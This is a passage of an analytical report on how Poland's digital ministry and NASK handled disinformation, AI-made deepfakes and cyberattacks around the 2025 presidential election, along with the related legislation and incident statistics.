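Meta denied any foreign interference and said the pages' administrator had confirmed their identity and was in Poland. The ministry replied in its election report that foreign operators could pass such checks, which used a phone number, an identity document and a device's location. NASK's analysis of related web domains had found links to people and companies abroad. Meta and NASK could both have been right, because an administrator in Poland can spend foreign money, but neither published evidence of where the money came from.

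NASK also announced on 14 May that Meta had banned the advertisements. Notes from Poland's *Polish NGO implicated in alleged illegal election ads favouring frontrunner Trzaskowski* (2025) reports that this was wrong. The news website Wirtualna Polska (WP) found that the paid campaign had reached its planned end. The ministry later accepted that whoever paid for the advertisements had probably let them expire or switched them off.

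WP published its main findings on 15 May. Three people from the videos said that they had been encouraged to take part by people from Akcja Demokracja, a Polish NGO that had organised protests against the previous Law and Justice government. The NGO replied that it had only passed on a request from its IT supplier for volunteers to appear in videos encouraging people to vote. WP identified the supplier as Estratos Digital, a Vienna company led by two Hungarians, one of them a former minister responsible for the intelligence services. An American fund with ties to the Democratic Party owned most of the company. The investigative website OKO.press, which had followed the advertisements for some time, pointed out that foreigners could legally help with such a campaign and that only foreign funding would break the election code.

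Trzaskowski's campaign denied any involvement, and Notes from Poland found no evidence of it. But the president of Akcja Demokracja, Jakub Kocjan, had recently been an assistant to an MP from Trzaskowski's party. The week before, he had attended a NASK event about safe elections that Gawkowski also attended.

Nawrocki's campaign called the affair "the biggest election scandal" in a video, according to 300Polityka's *Nie pozwól sobie ukraść wyborów* (2025). Janusz Cieszyński, a former digital affairs minister from Law and Justice, said that NASK had worked with Kocjan when it already knew about the advertisements. He demanded that NASK dismiss the official responsible for the area. An opposition MP complained that NASK had taken weeks to act.

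The complaint about delay has some basis, because the ministry writes that the campaign began in April and that NASK reported it in the second week of May. However, Polskie Radio reported that NASK informed the ABW before the case became public, and that the ABW briefed the president and prime minister.

The "provocation" theory is harder to defend. NASK published no evidence for it, and WP's findings pointed to people who sympathised with Trzaskowski. The theory also suited the governing side, because it made Trzaskowski the likely victim of advertisements that praised him, though that doesn't prove NASK was biased. An institute under a coalition minister should have been especially careful about announcing such a theory four days before a vote.

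Gawkowski's deputy, Olszewski (2026), answered an MP's questions about this on 7 April 2026. He wrote that NASK had put forward research hypotheses, and that it had not named the candidate who benefited because it did not want to spread the advertisements' message further. He also wrote that NASK had not cooperated with people connected to Akcja Demokracja. His letter does not mention Kocjan's visit, though attending an event may not count as cooperation.

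NASK found that some of the same foreign people and companies had links to a second campaign, in which a foundation offered to pay influencers to discuss sensitive social topics before the vote. A representative of the foundation said it did not plan to support any candidate. NASK passed both cases to the ABW.

A prosecutor in Kraków opened an investigation on 9 June 2025 under article 299 of the criminal code, which covers money laundering. Ten months later, Olszewski said it was still under way and mentioned no charges. He added that neither the ministry nor NASK has the power to trace payments. The ministry had sent NASK's report on the advertisements to parliament as a restricted document, so the public can't read it. The justice ministry told MPs that a search of the prosecutors' national database had found no case begun by the ABW over the Facebook material.

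Under Polish law, only voters and election committees may campaign, but since a change in 2018, other organisations that do so have faced no penalty.

### AI-made accounts and fake advertisements after the election

In the last quarter of 2025, scammers ran advertisements on YouTube for a supposed "national income support programme", using a deepfake of Nawrocki, by then president, and the likeness of the journalist Bogdan Rymanowski. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues write that people sent NASK screenshots but usually could not provide the advertisement's address. Google removed an advertisement when NASK's analysts found a direct link to it.

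In December 2025, TikTok accounts, including one called "Prawilne_Polki", used AI-made videos of young women who did not exist to urge Poland to leave the EU. The main audience was aged 15 to 30. NASK found 11 such accounts: six on TikTok, four on X and one on Facebook. TikTok blocked all six, while the others were still active at the end of the period NASK studied. NASK calls the campaign organised but does not say who was behind it.

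Meta had introduced face recognition in the EU in March 2025 to find scams that use public figures' faces. CERT Polska (2025), NASK's incident response team, reported that the figures would have to provide their data to be protected. A year later, the NASK team still judged that Meta had no effective way to find and block deepfakes in the EU before someone reported them.

Gawkowski raised fraudulent advertising with Meta in summer 2026. He cited a test by CERT Polska in which Meta refused to remove 106 of 122 advertisements (87%) reported as fraudulent. According to Notes from Poland, Meta replied that it "does not seek to profit from" such advertising and that it had removed 137,000 fraudulent advertisements in Poland between July 2025 and June 2026, most of them before anyone reported them. That figure does not show how many advertisements the company missed. CERT Polska's sample is small,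 but it tests how Meta responds when a Polish authority asks for help.

### The DSA bill and the free-speech objection

During 2024 and 2025, the ministry worked on a bill to apply the DSA in Poland. Nawrocki vetoed it on 9 January 2026. In June, Standerski (2026), another of Gawkowski's deputies, told parliament that the ministry was preparing a new bill.

Opponents of such laws fear that officials will use them to silence critics. In January 2025 Gawkowski promised "no censorship" under the Election Umbrella, but in its election report the ministry complained that accusations of attacking free speech had created a "vicious circle" that prevented effective action. This complaint does not answer the objection, and the advertising dispute had just given critics an example of a state institute making a politically sensitive claim that it could not prove.

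The existing system also poses problems for free speech, because NASK makes informal requests and private companies decide on them, often without giving reasons. In the third quarter of 2025, X began telling users when NASK had used its legal request form to ask for action against their posts. People should know when a state body wants their posts removed, though Kaczmarczyk and colleagues list these notices among the difficulties of working with X. The DSA requires platforms to tell users about official removal orders.

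A good national law could therefore protect users as well as help the government. When an MP, Wojciech Szarama, asked what the ministry was doing about "preventive censorship" on Facebook, Standerski made a version of this argument, pointing to the vetoed bill and the work on its replacement.

Gawkowski opened the public presentation of NASK's 2025 figures in Warsaw on 5 March 2026. UODO's *Deputy President of the PL SA on the challenges of content moderation* (2026) reports that the data protection office's deputy president, Agnieszka Grzelak, called there for faster handling of the most dangerous content, but also for clear reasons from platforms and real rights of appeal for users. She added that Poland needed its own legislation to apply the DSA fully. The European Commission had taken Poland to the EU's Court of Justice in 2025 for failing to implement it.

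## How he joins AI-made disinformation to cyberattacks

Gawkowski presents false content and hacking as parts of one attack on Poland. On 10 January 2025, the day he announced the discovery of the GRU-linked group, he also said "Russia is waging a cyberwar against Poland", according to Polskie Radio's *Poland identifies Russia-led group seeking to influence elections* (2025). The group was spreading disinformation, but he said the response included protecting the National Electoral Commission's computer systems.

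The Election Umbrella programme also treated disinformation and cyberattacks together, as did Gawkowski's signed notice on threats to the election. Polskie Radio's *Poland launches cybersecurity measures to protect presidential election* (2025) reported that the programme offered to train candidates' staff in monitoring social media, securing web domains and protecting passwords.

Gawkowski made the argument most forcefully at a defence conference in May, less than two weeks before the first round. Antoniuk reports in *Poland accuses Russia of ‘unprecedented’ interference ahead of presidential election* that Gawkowski described disinformation and cyberattacks as parts of a single Russian effort to disrupt the vote. He named water and sewage systems, heat and power plants and government agencies as targets, and said that Russian cyberattacks on Poland had more than doubled that year.

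An attack on a waterworks could serve the same purpose as a false terrorism warning, since both make the state look unable to protect people. But Russia was attacking Polish infrastructure before the campaign and continued afterwards. Calling such an attack election interference requires evidence that the attackers had the election in mind, and the reports of Gawkowski's speech contain none.

### The numbers in his May speech

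Gawkowski told the conference that "during every minute of my speech" Poland had recorded several incidents involving critical infrastructure, according to EDMO. Whether this is true depends on what he meant by an incident. CSIRT GOV, the ABW's response team for government systems and critical infrastructure, confirmed 1,544 incidents between 1 February and 1 June 2025, according to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji. That is about 13 a day. The ABW's early-warning system also raised more than 2.2 million automatic alarms, which is about 13 a minute if they cover the same four months.

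Gawkowski was therefore probably counting something like alarms. The system raises an alarm when it detects a possible threat where an institution's network meets the internet, which is much less serious than a successful attack on a power plant.

His claim that attacks had more than doubled is also hard to match to the published figures. CSIRT GOV's report on 2025, *Raport o stanie bezpieczeństwa cyberprzestrzeni RP*, records 5,033 incidents, 26% more than in 2024. The team attributes the increase partly to better detection and reporting and partly to more activity by hacktivists, hackers with a political cause. The quarterly number barely changed around the election, from 1,202 in the first quarter to 1,237 in the second. These figures cover attackers of every kind and leave out most of the work of Poland's other two national response teams, so Russian attacks may still have doubled.

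The concern about power plants that Gawkowski raised in his May speech looks more justified in hindsight. On 29 December 2025 attackers hit the Polish energy sector, which kept electricity and heat running. CSIRT GOV calls this the first attack with destructive potential in Polish cyberspace.

### Attacks on the parties

On 2 April 2025, Tusk wrote that his party, Civic Platform, had suffered a cyberattack and that foreign interference in the election had begun. He said the security services saw an "eastern footprint". The head of his office, Jan Grabiec, said the attackers had tried to take control of the computers of party employees and election staff, according to Notes from Poland's *Foreign election interference behind cyberattack on Polish ruling party, says Tusk* (2025). Grabiec knew of no specific damage. He left it to the security services to say whether Russia or Belarus was responsible,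 but added that Belarusians often acted for the Russian services.

Gawkowski was more careful. Reuters' *Poland's Tusk cites foreign interference after party hit by cyberattack* (2025) reported that he called the incident serious on X and said the services were working intensively on it. Neither Reuters nor Notes from Poland quotes him naming a culprit that day.

Two days later, a government official blamed hacker groups linked to Belarus and Russia. According to Polskie Radio's *Polish ruling party hacked, officials blame Russia, Belarus* (2025), the hackers took over a local activist's email account and used it to send malicious links to several of the party's lawmakers, until a suspicious recipient alerted the authorities. Many groups use this method, so it does little to identify the attackers.

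A data leak also affected Mentzen's opposition party, New Hope. On 17 March, NASK's response team learned that someone had published the personal data of about 2,500 party members, including national identity numbers. The data came from a service that collected membership fees. NASK got the original links blocked, but people who had already downloaded the data kept posting it elsewhere. The ministry writes that NASK could not obtain technical details of how the attackers got in.

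The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) launched DDoS attacks on 19 Polish websites on 16 May and on 39 on 18 May, the day of the first round. Notes from Poland reported that Tusk announced the first attack while it was still under way and said it was targeting Civic Platform and two of its coalition partners, the Polish People's Party and The Left, the alliance that includes Gawkowski's party.

These attacks sound less serious in the ministry's later account. None of the known targets was a website in use by a presidential candidate, and some were left over from the 2023 parliamentary campaign. The administrator of one party's site had restricted access to it himself. Another administrator told NASK he would deal with the problem after the election weekend.

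Voters were more likely to notice the fake text messages. On the evening of 14 May, someone posing as Civic Platform's campaign began sending texts. NASK received 144 reports of fake texts connected with the first round and 15 with the runoff. It gave telephone operators a pattern so they could block the messages.

### Protecting the computer systems

NASK also scanned 591 domains and 16,998 subdomains connected with the election committees for weaknesses that attackers could use. It found 3,256 vulnerabilities or configuration errors, of which 121 were high-risk. Some would have let an attacker change a website or take it offline. Others left a domain unprotected against fake emails sent in its name, which can be used for disinformation as well as fraud.

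Other measures concerned the voting itself:

- The ministry shielded more than 80 institutions from DDoS attacks, including the armed forces and services directly involved in the election.
- Polling stations received QR codes for checking that a voter's digital identity card came from the real government app.
- The digital and foreign ministries tightened online registration for voting abroad, so that an attacker could not easily move large numbers of voters to foreign polling stations without their knowledge.
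- NASK kept the school internet network running, since many polling stations are in schools. It stopped three DDoS attacks on the network during the runoff. The only fault that a school with a polling station reported in the first round turned out to be a tripped fuse.

CSIRT GOV confirmed 1,544 incidents, of which 27 (under 2%) concerned bodies involved in the election. Five of the 27 were phishing or similar deception, five were leaks of sensitive data and three were outages. Only one was an attempted or successful break-in, and one was in the category that includes disinformation. The figures exclude the agency's classified work.

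The ministry concludes that no cyberattack affected the electoral process, and nothing in the published record contradicts this. The ministry credits the Election Umbrella. Its scans and DDoS protection probably helped, but the ministry can't show how much damage the attackers would otherwise have done. Poles also vote on paper and local commissions count the ballots by hand, which makes it hard to change a result by hacking.

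### Where hacking and false content meet

Gawkowski's best example is from 2024, before the campaign, when hackers broke into the systems of PAP, the state news agency, and published a false report of a partial mobilisation. He blamed Russian hackers and said that the first data from the servers confirmed a planned attack, TVP World reported. The break-in made the story much more believable by putting it on the news feed that other Polish media rely on.

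The group UNC1151 has worked this way for years. It steals login details, which an influence operation called Ghostwriter then uses. The investigative outlet VSquare linked Ghostwriter to the publication of emails from the account of Michał Dworczyk, a senior official in the previous government. The group was still active in 2026. According to The Record, its hackers search stolen email accounts for contacts, documents and linked social media profiles that they can take over. Researchers link the group to Belarus, though VSquare also found important similarities with hackers tied to the GRU.

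CSIRT GOV writes that UNC1151 "once again" tried to influence a Polish election in 2025, through both disinformation and hacking. This is the strongest official support for Gawkowski's argument, because it attributes both activities to one group. The fake texts may have been part of that effort. Similar messages went out before the 2023 election, that time in the name of Law and Justice, and repeated themes from an email campaign that investigators tied to UNC1151. The ministry notes the resemblance but does not say that the group sent the texts in 2025.

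The 2023 case had already caused an argument in parliament. Paweł Jabłoński, an opposition MP, asked which party the "gigantic" operation from the east that Gawkowski described had targeted. One of Gawkowski's deputies, Gramatyka (2025), confirmed in his reply that a large-scale operation took place before the 2023 election.

Investment scams that use deepfakes of politicians also combine false content with cybercrime. But criminals usually run them, so the scams fit poorly with the idea of a single hostile state.

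Gawkowski is right that some groups combine hacking with AI-made disinformation. Both were used during the 2025 campaign, but most of the AI-made material had no connection to hacking. The ministry describes eight influence operations and does not mention a break-in in any of them.

### What the law covers

Poland's cybersecurity act defines cybersecurity as the ability of information systems to resist actions that harm the confidentiality, integrity, availability or authenticity of data and related services. The false PAP report fell under the act because someone had broken into the agency's systems. The same report on an anonymous Facebook page would have been outside the act, as would a deepfake of a candidate posted from an ordinary account.

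Olszewski (2025) told parliament before the election that disinformation had no settled, binding definition in Polish law, and that cases of false or misleading information could be very hard to prove.

There are good reasons to keep the two areas apart. Technicians can usually establish whether someone has broken into a server, but deciding whether a political claim is misleading often takes a judgement that people will dispute. One minister's office with legal powers over both could use the urgency of a cyberattack to justify removing speech. But a group like UNC1151 takes advantage of the division, because the people who find the stolen account may not be the people who notice the false story. Sharing information between the two teams would solve much of that problem without giving either new powers over content.

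The government has kept the division. On 23 January 2026, parliament passed an amendment to the act that mainly implements NIS 2, an EU directive on network and information security. The amendment extends the act to more sectors, requires important companies and institutions to manage risks and report incidents, and introduces new fines. The digital minister can now designate a technology supplier as high-risk and issue orders to limit the effects of a critical incident.

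The amendment also strengthens Gawkowski's third office, that of cybersecurity plenipotentiary, by attaching it permanently to the digital ministry and putting its holder in charge of the government's team for critical incidents. It also gives a legal basis to the Joint Cybersecurity Operations Centre, where the response teams and security services have met since 2022. The government plans to turn the centre into a national cybersecurity institution with its own budget and a single contact point for reporting incidents.

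Rada Ministrów's *Strategia Cyberbezpieczeństwa Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej* (2026), the cybersecurity strategy the cabinet adopted on 10 March, sets out these plans but describes disinformation as only "indirectly" connected to cybersecurity. It covers disinformation in two cases: when a hostile campaign combines it with cyberattacks, and when the state teaches people to resist hostile activity online. This position is much narrower than that of Gawkowski, who is deputy prime minister in the government that adopted it.

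Poland handles foreign disinformation separately from cybersecurity. After the election, the prime minister turned the foreign ministry's disinformation team into a permanent interministerial one. Gawkowski's ministry takes part in both systems, but Poland still has no single office that deals with both hacking and false content.

### AI as a tool

In his statements about the election, Gawkowski treats AI as a tool of hostile states and criminals. He sees the danger as coming from the Russian services and the people they recruit, so deepfakes concern him for the same reason as DDoS attacks.

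CSIRT GOV takes a similar view. It reports that attackers clearly used AI more in 2025 to write and translate phishing messages, search for software weaknesses and produce disinformation. Some malicious programs used AI to generate their own commands. The team still describes the deception aimed at Polish targets as "evolution" and not "revolution", because most of the techniques return every year.

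Gawkowski has continued to speak about cyberattacks since the election. In December 2025 he confirmed that hackers had got into staff email accounts at the Public Procurement Office, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland confirms cyberattack on public procurement authority* (2025). He said the authorities had taken "all necessary measures" to secure the systems.

Gawkowski came closer to treating AI as a danger in itself in July 2025, after Grok, the chatbot on Musk's platform X, generated insults about Tusk and other Polish politicians. He told RMF FM that free speech belonged to people, not to artificial intelligence, and that his ministry would report the matter to the European Commission. He objected to the chatbot's output but did not claim that a foreign service was behind it. But he wanted the Commission to act against X, the company responsible, much as he had wanted platforms to answer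 for false content during the election.
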